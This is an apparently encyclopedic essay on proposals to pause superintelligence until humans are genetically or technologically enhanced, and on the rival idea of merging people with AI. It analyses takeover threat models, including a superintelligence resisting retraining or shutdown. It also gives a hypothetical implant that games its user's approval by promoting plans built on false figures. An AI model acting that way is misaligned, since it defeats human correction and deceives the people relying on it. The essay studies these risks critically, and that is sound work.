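# Building superintelligence only after enhancing human intelligence

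## What is being proposed, and how the idea arose

Supporters of the enhancement-first position want governments to stop work on superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. During the stop, biologists and doctors would look for ways to enhance people, making them considerably more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. The enhanced people would then work out whether to build a superintelligence and how to do it safely. The best-known supporters are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked on technical AI safety for many years and now campaigns for the stop.

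They fear a failure of alignment, meaning that an AI system would not reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity, would want it to pursue. They first ask for an enforced halt, of whatever length, to work that leads towards superintelligence. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time". They would still allow some AI. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the same site, they suggest that narrow systems aimed at biotechnology could speed up the work on enhancement.

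### Why the first attempt might have to succeed

Most engineering advances through failure. When a bridge falls, engineers study the wreck so that the next one stands. Yudkowsky and Soares think this process won't work for superintelligence. As long as an AI system is weaker than the people who run it, they can find its faults, switch it off and train it again. But if a system strong enough to defeat them has the wrong aims, it has both a reason to prevent the repair and the means to do so. Researchers can safely test their methods only on the weaker kind of system, yet those methods have to work on the stronger kind. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* Yudkowsky and Soares call these two stages Before and After, and they want researchers to be able to cross from one to the other "on the very first try".

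The argument depends on the line being fairly sharp. If AI systems grow stronger in many small steps, and each generation shows milder forms of the next one's faults, researchers may get a lot of practice before the attempt that counts. People who expect that kind of progress have much less reason to want enhancement. But a single decisive crossing would require people competent to make it, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that probably nobody now alive is.

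### What IQ measures, and how much of it people want

People discussing enhancement usually measure intelligence in IQ points. Test makers scale the scores to follow a bell curve with a population average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130. An IQ is therefore closer to a rank than to a quantity. Someone who scores 150 ranks far above someone who scores 100, but is not one and a half times as intelligent.

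The same number of extra points therefore means very different things at different places on the scale. For three starting scores, the table gives the new score and the share of people who would score at least that high if the bell curve held even at the extremes.

| Starting IQ | With 30 more points | With 50 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (average) | 130, about 1 in 44 | 150, about 1 in 2,300 |
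| 130 | 160, about 1 in 32,000 | 180, about 1 in 20 million |
| 145 | 175, about 1 in 3.5 million | 195, about 1 in 8 billion |

A gain of fifty IQ points would turn an average child into the sort of person a large school might see once in a generation, and would leave someone who started at 145 with perhaps one equal on Earth. Nobody can check figures that high, since a test maker would have to examine about eight billion people to expect a single score of 195.

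Yudkowsky and Soares describe the enhanced people they have in mind as "one or two steps" beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, but give no number. The most explicit target is in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), where Tsvi Benson-Tilsen calls for many people seven standard deviations above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and a trillion is several times the number of people who have ever lived. Benson-Tilsen does not aim higher because changing the process that creates humans is risky, and going further would add unnecessary risk.

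Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a very imperfect proxy for problem-solving ability, but one that is measurable and good enough for finding the relevant genes. The abilities Benson-Tilsen hopes to raise include creativity, wisdom, taste, judgement and skill at philosophical problems, which a timed test of patterns and vocabulary measures only partly at best. IQ also doesn't measure whether someone is honest, careful or kind, and these traits matter a lot in a person who will design a superintelligence.

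### The methods on offer

The methods differ in whom they would change and in how far they exist. Most of the following list comes from Benson-Tilsen's overview.

- In embryo selection, parents in fertility treatment choose which embryo to implant by its polygenic score, a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants.
- Repeated selection would put cells through several rounds of such choosing in the laboratory, and then make an egg, a sperm or an embryo from the best of them.
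- Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so that the person's descendants inherit the change.
- Cloning would give a child the genome of an exceptionally able person.
- Gene editing in adults would carry favourable variants into the brain cells of people already alive.
- Signalling molecules might switch an adult brain into states that favour learning or problem-solving, such as those of childhood.
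- Transplants would add neurons grown in a laboratory to a living brain.
- Implants would use electrodes to connect a brain with a computer, with another brain, with tissue in a dish, or with distant parts of itself.
- Brain emulation, which many of these authors call uploading, means running a working copy of a particular brain on a computer, where programmers could speed it up or alter it.
- Tools and habits of thought, from the printing press and the search engine to mathematical proof and well-run research groups, help people think without changing the brain's biology.

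### From Vinge to Bostrom

The contrast between improving people and building machines is older than MIRI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass every human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, took up this idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. Vinge predicted that intelligence greater than human would appear between 2005 and 2030, and noted that it could come from "Intelligence Amplification" instead of AI, as people were joined ever more closely to computers and networks.

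Vinge thought enhancing human intelligence was "a much easier road" than working out what a mind is and then building one, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in humans. Most of the projects he recommended were modest, including chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, portable access to networks, and software to help groups think together. A few were bolder, such as putting electrodes in the brains of developing animal embryos.

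Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but could not conclude that it was. An early reader had objected that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might even be kinder. Vinge also did not believe in a halt, arguing that automation brings such advantages in business and war that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Vinge thus offered the alternative route to superintelligence that the enhancement-first position relies on, but rejected the halt that it also requires.

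Yudkowsky's early views were even further from this proposal. According to Malo Bourgon, in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Even then, Yudkowsky wanted to build a safe AI before anyone enhanced humans. Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press), suggests that building AI may be easier than enhancing humans, just as building a Boeing 747 may be easier than inflating a bird to the same size, and that in that case waiting for enhancement could be fatal. The chapter adds that Yudkowsky might "switch jobs" if some form of enhancement proved easier and safer than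 AI, and powerful enough to matter.

The cryptographer Wei Dai argued the opposite when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Dai argued that there must be some level of intelligence below which people have practically no chance of building a safe superintelligence. Humans seem at best barely smart enough to build a dangerous one, and it would be a strange coincidence if both required the same level of intelligence. Dai therefore proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people of von Neumann's level (IQ 180 or above, in Dai's estimate), while trying to delay all significant work on AI. This is nearly the present enhancement-first position, but it is more modest than Benson-Tilsen's version, which calls for people of a kind that has probably never existed. The bell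 curve implies that about 400 people alive today are already at the level Dai hoped to reproduce.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wider public with *Superintelligence*, published on 3 July 2014 according to the EA Forum's *Superintelligence (book)*. Its second chapter covers five possible routes to superintelligence, which *SRG 4*, a post from MIRI's online reading group on the book, lists as AI, brain emulation, better biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and well-organised networks of people and machines. Bostrom also wrote a paper that year with Carl Shulman on selecting embryos over repeated rounds. In these works, enhancement is one of several paths to superintelligence, and pursuing it does not yet depend on a halt to AI development.

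### MIRI's turn, and the book of 2025

MIRI came to support a halt after its own research had disappointed it. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme the institute had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a sceptical review of the later book, opens with this episode. The institute's view of politics changed in 2023. GPT-4 was more capable than some of its staff had expected, which shortened the time they thought was left, and the public and politicians were more receptive to warnings of extinction than anyone at MIRI had foreseen. In March of that year Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce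 the most powerful AI models.

Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, set out the change in strategy in January 2024. MIRI's first aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, while technical research would continue but probably rank lower. One colleague dissented in the same document, arguing that research was what MIRI did best. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that the institute had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments. By the end of May, Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, put the objective more bluntly as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI systems everywhere.

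Bourgon's document discusses enhancement only in its notes, in connection with how the halt would end. MIRI would regard it as a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, so the halt needs a stated condition under which governments would lift it. Regulators might struggle to recognise when AI had become safe to continue. Soares had suggested that researchers pursue brain emulation or enhancement instead, where the risks are lower and success is easier to recognise. Bourgon reports that both Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its present ability and should leave the problem to smarter successors. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope for the plan, so it was never simply the institute's position.

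Yudkowsky and Soares brought the case to general readers in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its core claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will lose control of it by default. The enhancement proposal is on the book's website, which has a page for recruiting scientists and funders, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*. By then the emphasis had moved from emulation, Bourgon's example in 2024, to biotechnology, and the page's reading list is mostly about genetics. Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement the most promising of several things to try during a halt, but say it remains very uncertain whether it would work. They offer to cooperate with anyone who wants the halt but dislikes the rest of their proposal. In November 2025, Benson-Tilsen, who works on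 enhancement, was still inviting counterarguments. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) asks whether enhancement would raise or lower the risk from AI, and allows that the answer might be a reason to give up the work.

### Four answers

Enhancing human intelligence first is one of four main proposals for what should happen next if governments could slow or stop the race to superintelligence.

Another is merger, in which human minds gradually join with AI, through implants or brain emulation, until people themselves become superintelligent. Vinge's most extravagant hope was that humans would become their own successors in this way. Merger differs from the enhancement-first position in who ends up with the power, since Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter researchers who remain recognisably human and then build a separate machine. They also doubt that a merger could keep up if AI development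 continued unrestrained. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* they compare the attempt to using the technology of 1908 to build a cyborg horse to race a Model T.

Supporters of controlled development would keep building stronger AI, but slowly and under international supervision, and would use it for safety research. The fullest version of this proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, expects alignment to be solvable given enough time, so he sees no need to wait for a generation of smarter people.

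The last answer is never to build superintelligence. Some who say this are bioconservatives, who hold that technology should not be used to change human nature or design children, and they reject enhancement as firmly as superintelligence. Others cannot think of a condition for going ahead that they would trust. Commenting on Malo Bourgon's announcement, one reader welcomed MIRI's change of course and wanted no superintelligence until humanity had outgrown war and the pursuit of personal gain. The reader put the date between a hundred years away and never, "probably closer to the 'never' end".

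## The case for making people smarter first

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is possible but too hard for today's researchers to solve, even with another decade of careful work. Their case for waiting for enhanced people depends on both claims. If nobody could ever solve alignment, enhancement would be pointless and the halt should last forever. If today's researchers could solve it within that decade, there would be no need to make anyone smarter first.

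They write that alignment does not look "fundamentally unsolvable" to them, but they offer no proof. The claim is modest, since a problem can have a solution that the people facing it have no hope of finding. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). If someone had asked NASA in the 1970s for a contagious virus that reverses ageing, its engineers would not have come close, even though they were serious and careful.

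### Real solutions and false ones

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is the medieval alchemists, who believed they were close to turning lead into gold. Physicists can now do this, in minute amounts, by knocking particles out of the lead nucleus. The two think that knowing how to make gold ought to feel different from merely feeling enlightened about it, but that the alchemists, with the skills of their time, reliably fooled themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment researchers are now in the same position, so their belief that they have a solution is poor evidence that they have one. They see the same fault throughout science, where people cling to pet theories until experiments force them to stop, and sometimes until they die.

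A made-up example shows why this matters so much. Suppose researchers produce 1,000 alignment proposals, of which 50 would work, and good reviewers accept 90 percent of the sound proposals and 10 percent of the unsound ones. They will accept 45 sound proposals and 95 unsound ones, so an accepted proposal has about a one-in-three chance of working. To raise that chance to 99 percent, the reviewers could accept only about one in 2,000 unsound proposals. More reviewers would help only if they made different mistakes, and the alchemists largely made the same mistakes as one another.

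Humility alone would not fix this. A person is calibrated if the things they give a 90 percent chance happen about 90 percent of the time. A reviewer who gave every one of the 1,000 proposals a 5 percent chance would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing among them. An organisation that only told its staff to be less confident would approve nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares want people who are calibrated and can also pick out the fifty.

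Some researchers who are more hopeful about alignment accept part of this. According to Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the AI companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they would still work once AI surpasses human level. Better experiments might supply that evidence, though.

The history of chemistry also suggests a less drastic remedy than enhancement. Chemists left alchemy behind without changing their brains. They weighed what went into a reaction and what came out, published their methods and repeated one another's experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that these methods work by letting people learn from failure. The example of the alchemists therefore supports enhancement only if researchers can't learn about superintelligence from their failures.

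### Why nobody could repair the mistake

Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that they can't, drawing comparisons with space probes and war. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. The engineers had foreseen that something might need fixing, so they built the lander to take new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update for the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction.

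The means of repair was part of the machine and broke like any other part. Yudkowsky thinks plans to retrain or switch off a faulty superintelligence have the same weakness.

Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment on Earth, and knew the relevant physics exactly. But no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity.

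Yudkowsky answers people who trust in practice on weaker AI systems with the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French soldiers would have many chances to fight German soldiers and learn from each fight, but France had only one chance at the war as a whole. It lost when the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than French planners had expected.

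These comparisons don't by themselves show that we need people smarter than NASA's engineers. Ordinary humans built Viking 1, which landed safely and ran for six years. Yudkowsky argues that NASA understood its machines down to the physics and still lost Mars Observer, whereas AI companies resemble alchemists. The need for enhancement comes from having only one attempt while understanding very little. If researchers came to understand AI systems as well as engineers understand rockets, NASA's level of care might be enough.

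Critics also question the claim that practice on weaker systems would teach little. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which draws mostly on earlier work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and others, argues that the core argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is much weaker than they claim. The disagreement is over how much an AI's good behaviour on easily graded tasks in harmless training settings reveals about its behaviour afterwards. Irving is sceptical that good behaviour carries over by itself, and points out that developers notice and try again when an experiment in making AI more capable produces a weak model, but may not be able to try again after a serious enough failure of alignment.

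### One or two steps beyond Einstein

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as evidence that people can sometimes solve a hard problem without a long series of failures. He worked out general relativity from little evidence, decades before anyone could put a clock in orbit and see that it runs at a different rate from clocks on the ground. Such feats are rare even among the best scientists, and Einstein himself was not reliable. In 1913 he published an incorrect version of the theory and defended it for about two years. This means that one more Einstein would not be enough, which fits the claim that alignment needs people beyond his level.

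Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that smarter people might notice when they were rationalising or looking only for evidence on their own side. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but they might stop expecting clever-sounding plans to work when they would not, so that "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed". They would have doubts and keep working in cases where an ordinary researcher would be wrongly confident.

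In a discussion on LessWrong, Yudkowsky objected to being described as believing that people could solve alignment on paper. He said that neither theory nor experiments on weak, safe systems would be enough, and that his message to humanity was "back off and augment", not "back off and solve it with a clever theory". The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked how augmented people would solve it, if not by one of those two methods. "They can solve it however they like", Yudkowsky replied, once they no longer expect things to work that sometimes don't. He said he had some guesses, but "any group that still needs my hints should wait and augment harder".

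Another commenter thought this attitude was harmful. Many physicists could never have worked out the basics of quantum mechanics or relativity, but did useful work once they had learned them. By the same reasoning, people who need hints about alignment might still contribute a lot.

Yudkowsky's reply is at least consistent, since today's researchers could easily misapply any method he named. But it gives governments no way to tell when the enhanced researchers are ready. Governments can't rely on the researchers' own confidence, because enhancement is meant to cure misplaced confidence. They could instead score the researchers' predictions in fields where humanity would survive a failure, such as drug trials or rocket design. But people who judge well under test conditions may judge badly under new ones, which is the problem Yudkowsky saw in Mars Observer. It is also unclear whether more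 intelligent people have better judgement of this kind.

### Starting from human motives

Greater ability is dangerous in any human or machine with the wrong aims. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is much smaller with humans, who come "pre-aligned". The most intelligent people have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and the same basic motives, including concern for others. An AI system may learn to talk like a person, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe its motives are very different and people can't discern them well. On their recruiting page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that some very intelligent people are also very altruistic, and that humans have some chance of telling kind people from somewhat sociopathic ones.

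The enhanced researchers would only need to be smart enough to work out how to build a superintelligence rather than grow one. Developers grow today's systems by using a training process to adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, without knowing what most of the numbers do. Building a superintelligence would mean designing it and knowing why it has its aims.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a human alignment problem remains in a weak sense. Members of a team designing a superintelligence may serve their own interests instead of the public's, and could do enormous harm that way. Yudkowsky and Soares call worry about a power grab entirely reasonable, but they expect the problem to be manageable if the candidates for enhancement are visibly altruistic from the start, enhancement goes slowly, and the researchers work in an institution with well-designed incentives.

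One commenter on LessWrong thought the AI companies already had a better version of this plan, which was to hand alignment research to AI, because society accepts much tighter control of machines than of people. Another replied that people already have tolerable motives and need more intelligence, whereas the companies have to give such motives to AI systems that are still becoming more intelligent.

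How long people keep this head start depends on how far enhancement takes them from the existing human range. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky warned against trying to breed people who are nicer than anyone has ever been, because selecting for one trait also changes others that go with it. He said "weird stuff will happen" to people outside the range for which human psychology evolved. The same warning presumably applies to intelligence. Reliable judgement seems to require large gains, which are riskier for familiar motives than small ones. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the people whose motives they trust as only modestly smarter, but one or two steps beyond Einstein is already further than almost anyone has ever been.

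### What Yudkowsky and Soares do not promise

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan needs a large number of enhanced researchers with years or decades to work, so AI companies would first have to stop racing to build superintelligence. Making people smarter than Einstein, they write, "is not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032". They doubt that even people raised well past Einstein's level, using medicine developed with AI, could design a safe superintelligence in a hurry.

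They would try other things besides enhancement. In the 2023 interview, Yudkowsky called enhancement one "Hail Mary" among others, a term for a desperate long pass at the end of an American football game. Another was to put people in brain scanners and train them to notice when they rationalise.

Enhanced people might be useful even if they never solved alignment, or even worked on it. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they might write better treaties, professional rules and social norms, and so make a reckless project less likely.

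### Benson-Tilsen and the reversal test

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, makes this broader case in the November 2025 essay, arguing that enhancement would probably reduce existential risk from AI, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The argument openly relies in part on the judgment of Yudkowsky, whom Benson-Tilsen considers the best strategist on the subject, and also draws on moral philosophy.

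*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect status quo bias, the error of judging an option better because it is the existing one. One study it cites asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who had reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it and 5.7 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those who had the less reliable service, 58.3 percent preferred to keep it and 5.8 percent preferred the reliable one. Bostrom and Ord suspect that people who object to raising human intelligence are making the same mistake, so they ask them whether lowering it would be better.

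Benson-Tilsen puts this question about existential risk. With its unstated step filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk.
2. If making them more intelligent would not reduce it either, then the present level must be a local optimum, meaning that it is safer than the levels just above and below it.
3. Very few of the levels that human intelligence could have are local optima, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one of them.
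4. Therefore, making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

Benson-Tilsen says this is not a proof. The conclusion also goes further than Bostrom and Ord do. They claim only that objectors must explain why the present level is best, and that there is reason to suspect them of bias if they can't.

A critic can most easily resist the argument by denying the first premise. Hardly anyone thinks the world would be better overall if people were less intelligent, but a critic who considers only AI could well think it would help, since a world with fewer gifted engineers would probably take longer to build a superintelligence. That critic passes the test. Bostrom and Ord allow for this in the case of the philosopher Michael Sandel, who objects to giving parents more control over their children's traits. Sandel seems to think that parents already have too much, so his view may not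 be status quo bias.

In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. More intelligence might reduce the risk up to some level and increase it beyond that. The test is therefore much better suited to a gain of a few IQ points than to Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations above the mean.

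Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to defend the present level of human intelligence. Evolution may already have found the best level, the burden of changing it may be too great, the possible losses may outweigh the gains, or people may have no duty to create others with better lives. The evolutionary argument is weak here, because evolution never selected people for safety with AI. The burden of change is a more serious objection. Bostrom and Ord had in mind burdens like new school curricula, which a society takes on once before enjoying permanent benefits. With AI, the change itself could be fatal. Greater intelligence might make humanity safer in the long run, but lead it to the dangerous technology before then.

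To take account of costs and risks, Bostrom and Ord added a thought experiment, the double reversal test. A poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors make up for it with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they originally were. Surely nobody should add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that it would then also be good to give people the therapy if there had never been any poison. The argument is persuasive about enhancement in general but less so about AI risk, because people who refuse to poison the water are thinking about their lives as a whole.

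Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that objectors can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. At most, then, the test shows that critics must give reasons, and they do have reasons in the case of AI.

### More ideas, and less reason to build AI

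Benson-Tilsen also gives a more direct reason to expect that extra intelligence would increase safety more than danger. Making an AI system that benefits people takes more understanding than making one that kills them, just as surgery takes more understanding than cutting someone with a knife, and running a nuclear reactor takes more than causing a meltdown. Making AI safe also requires thinking ahead, whereas people who only want a powerful AI can learn from their failures. Benson-Tilsen concludes that humanity lacks new ideas, and that more brainpower would supply them.

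This could be true without changing which kind of AI comes first. Suppose a dangerous superintelligence requires 10 more major ideas and a safe one requires 30, and the world has one such idea a year. The dangerous one becomes possible in 10 years and the safe one in 30. If enhancement doubles the rate of ideas, those times fall to 5 and 15 years. The dangerous one still comes first, and sooner, but governments have to hold it back for 10 years instead of 20. The argument is therefore a good reason to enhance people during a halt, but not without one.

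Benson-Tilsen expects human genius to weaken the motive for building AI as well. Enthusiasts promise that superintelligence would cure diseases, lengthen lives and make energy and housing cheap. If millions of geniuses were already doing these things, there would be less reason to risk building it, and AI developers would find it harder to justify their work to the public. A richer society could also spare more effort for monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties. The argument should work best on people who want superintelligence for these benefits, and less well on a company trying to beat its competitors or a government afraid of a rival's army. And if the enhancement has to be done on embryos, the resulting inventions are decades away.

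Benson-Tilsen believes that most people do not want anyone to push AI towards superintelligence, but some developers do it anyway. In this account, widely available enhancement would help the majority restrain those developers. If only a few people could get it, they might use it to escape restraint.

AI developers might also change their minds if they were more intelligent. A person who understands exponential growth well is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic, and Benson-Tilsen thinks more intelligent researchers would feel the danger of AI in the same way. Those who didn't would face social pressure. Researchers can now dismiss warnings from clever people who know little about AI, but they would find it harder to dismiss many people who were obviously cleverer and better informed. Benson-Tilsen admits that very intelligent people can still talk themselves into false beliefs,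 but thinks this is harder when they understand a danger concretely.

An obvious worry is that many of the new geniuses would work on AI themselves. Benson-Tilsen accepts this objection as valid, but replies that a society that draws its best minds into dangerous work has a very hard problem, which may itself take more brainpower to solve. Benson-Tilsen gives the same reply to people who say humanity needs better values or more wisdom, since these also depend on difficult thinking. The reply is too general to prove much. AI companies could equally say that a more capable AI could help fix whatever goes wrong with AI. Anyone who accepts this reasoning for people but rejects it for machines must be assuming that human motives are safer.

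## The case for a gradual merger of people and AI

Supporters of merger also trust human motives more than a machine's, but they want people to become the superintelligence instead of designing a separate one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes one route in *d/acc* (2025), an essay on speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. Developers would first build AI tools instead of highly autonomous agents. They would then use virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and brain-computer interfaces to tighten the feedback between people and AI. In the end, "the superintelligence is a tightly coupled combination of machines and us".

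### Implants, emulations and edited genes

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink with a similar aim. He told a court in April 2026 that its goal was "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Neuralink's first task is to treat patients with damaged neurons. Other companies hope to avoid surgery. One of them, Subsense, recruited the futurist Ray Kurzweil as an adviser in September 2026 (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

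*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the EA Forum, recommends brain emulations (perhaps with extra neurons), implants and genetically engineered brains, arguing that minds built like a human brain avoid the alignment problem entirely. It adds that these must arrive before AI reaches human level. One commenter thought that neither emulations nor good enough implants would arrive in time.

The philosopher David Pearce wants people to improve themselves and have no AI successor. *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (Pearce, 2020) contrasts this "co-evolution" with fusion, in which people merge with computers, and with replacement, in which computers supplant them. In his proposal, people would use AI to edit their own genes, and the smarter people who resulted would make better editing tools, and so on. In Pearce's *The Biointelligence Explosion*, people begin by editing single genes and eventually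 edit hundreds. Pearce rejects emulation because he believes that digital computers can never be conscious, so an uploaded person would experience nothing.

The obvious objection is that biology is too slow. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in the twentieth century, and Pearce concedes that even this rise may have stopped in well-nourished Western populations. He replies that AI will speed up the editing, and that the short genetic distance between chimpanzees and humans suggests that small changes can have enormous effects. But that distance is short only as a proportion of the genome. The two genomes differ at roughly 35 million single letters, and biologists don't know which of these differences account for human intelligence.

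Humanity could keep making itself more intelligent in this way for as long as it liked, deciding at each step what to change next. This could be described as never building superintelligence, since no separate machine would ever appear. But after enough changes the people would be largely artificial, and it would be hard to distinguish enhancing a person from building a machine.

### Why its supporters want it

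In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk compares the arrival of superintelligence with the rise of humans, who became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into small corners of the world, and some into cages. He hopes that linking people to AI would spread intelligence widely enough to stop anyone from monopolising it.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a similar reason in 2017. Altman, in *The Merge*, argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and AI should form "one team". He called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he described was for humanity to serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main one.)

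Hudson (2017) replied that Altman's picture "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". The argument also depends on nearly everyone merging. If a tenth of humanity merged with AI and the rest could not or would not, there would again be two groups of very unequal power.

Buterin thinks that unless a world government can detect every small group working on its own computers, someone will eventually build a superintelligence, and people who only use tools with their hands will be no match for it. Even if many competing superintelligences coexisted stably, they might keep humans as pets. He argues that merging with AI would let people keep a say in what happens. He also thinks AI developers would accept this message more readily than a demand to stop, because it gives them something to build.

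### When the machine does most of the thinking

Altman's own example of a merger is discouraging because the people in it aren't in control. He wrote that the merger had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. The algorithms optimize for goals their makers set, and Altman admitted that he had a very hard time resisting them.

*Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) offers a more attractive picture. Bashkansky, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a company that wants to turn brain signals into text without surgery. Bashkansky expects AI to become "a natural, joyful extension of you" and imagines a morning at work in 2027. A programmer wearing a headband looks at some charts and is vaguely confused by the labels. Conduit's model turns the confusion into a written instruction, guessing from the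 kinds of things the programmer might say, and an AI agent carries it out. Later the programmer makes coffee and thinks briefly about tomorrow's lunch with a job candidate, and the agent decides to update a chart for the occasion.

In this scene the programmer has a brief moment of interest, and the AI guesses what it meant and what to do about it. The programmer gets a lot done if the guesses are good, but may never notice if they are slightly skewed, because the programmer never formed a precise wish to compare the result with.

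The results of a merger depend heavily on the AI that is added. In a hypothetical case, the director of a children's charity has an implant that compares 1,000 ways to spend the budget and puts the three it ranks highest into her mind, where they feel like her own ideas. She then chooses one. If the implant ranks plans by how many children will recover, all three are good and she achieves more than she could alone.

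But suppose the AI's developers trained it to win its user's approval, so it ranks plans by how pleased the director will be with the results she hears about. Under an honest plan, she hears only about recoveries that happened. False figures can show any number of recoveries, so plans that rely on them take all three places. The director still chooses freely and out of kindness, but the plan she chooses does nothing for the children.

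The two versions have the same surgery, connection speed and human values, and differ only in the alignment of the implant. The director could refuse all three plans, but only if she recognised the fault, and the implant also supplies the information she would check them against. So somebody has to solve the alignment problem for the implant before the merger is safe. A commenter on *Biological superintelligence* made this point using the example of Doctor Octopus, the villain of *Spider-Man 2*, whose mechanical arms contain an AI that takes control of him and turns him evil.

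Buterin answers that human feedback at every step gives people less reason to hand high-level planning to the AI, which makes the AI less likely to do something wholly opposed to human values. This is plausible while the implant is weak, because its user can catch its mistakes and its makers can correct the next model. It becomes less plausible as the AI's reasoning outgrows what the user can follow, which is when the user would be superintelligent.

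Emulation and gene editing are less exposed to this objection, because they start from a human mind and need not add a foreign one. Their weakness is that each alteration might damage the motives that made the human a safe starting point. If each upgrade had a 98 percent chance of leaving a person's values intact, the chance that all of 50 upgrades would do so would be only about 36 percent. People could improve those odds by checking after each upgrade and undoing the bad ones. But the upgrade would have altered the judgement of the person best placed to assess it, so it would help to have unaltered people check too.

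### Would the same person come out at the other end?

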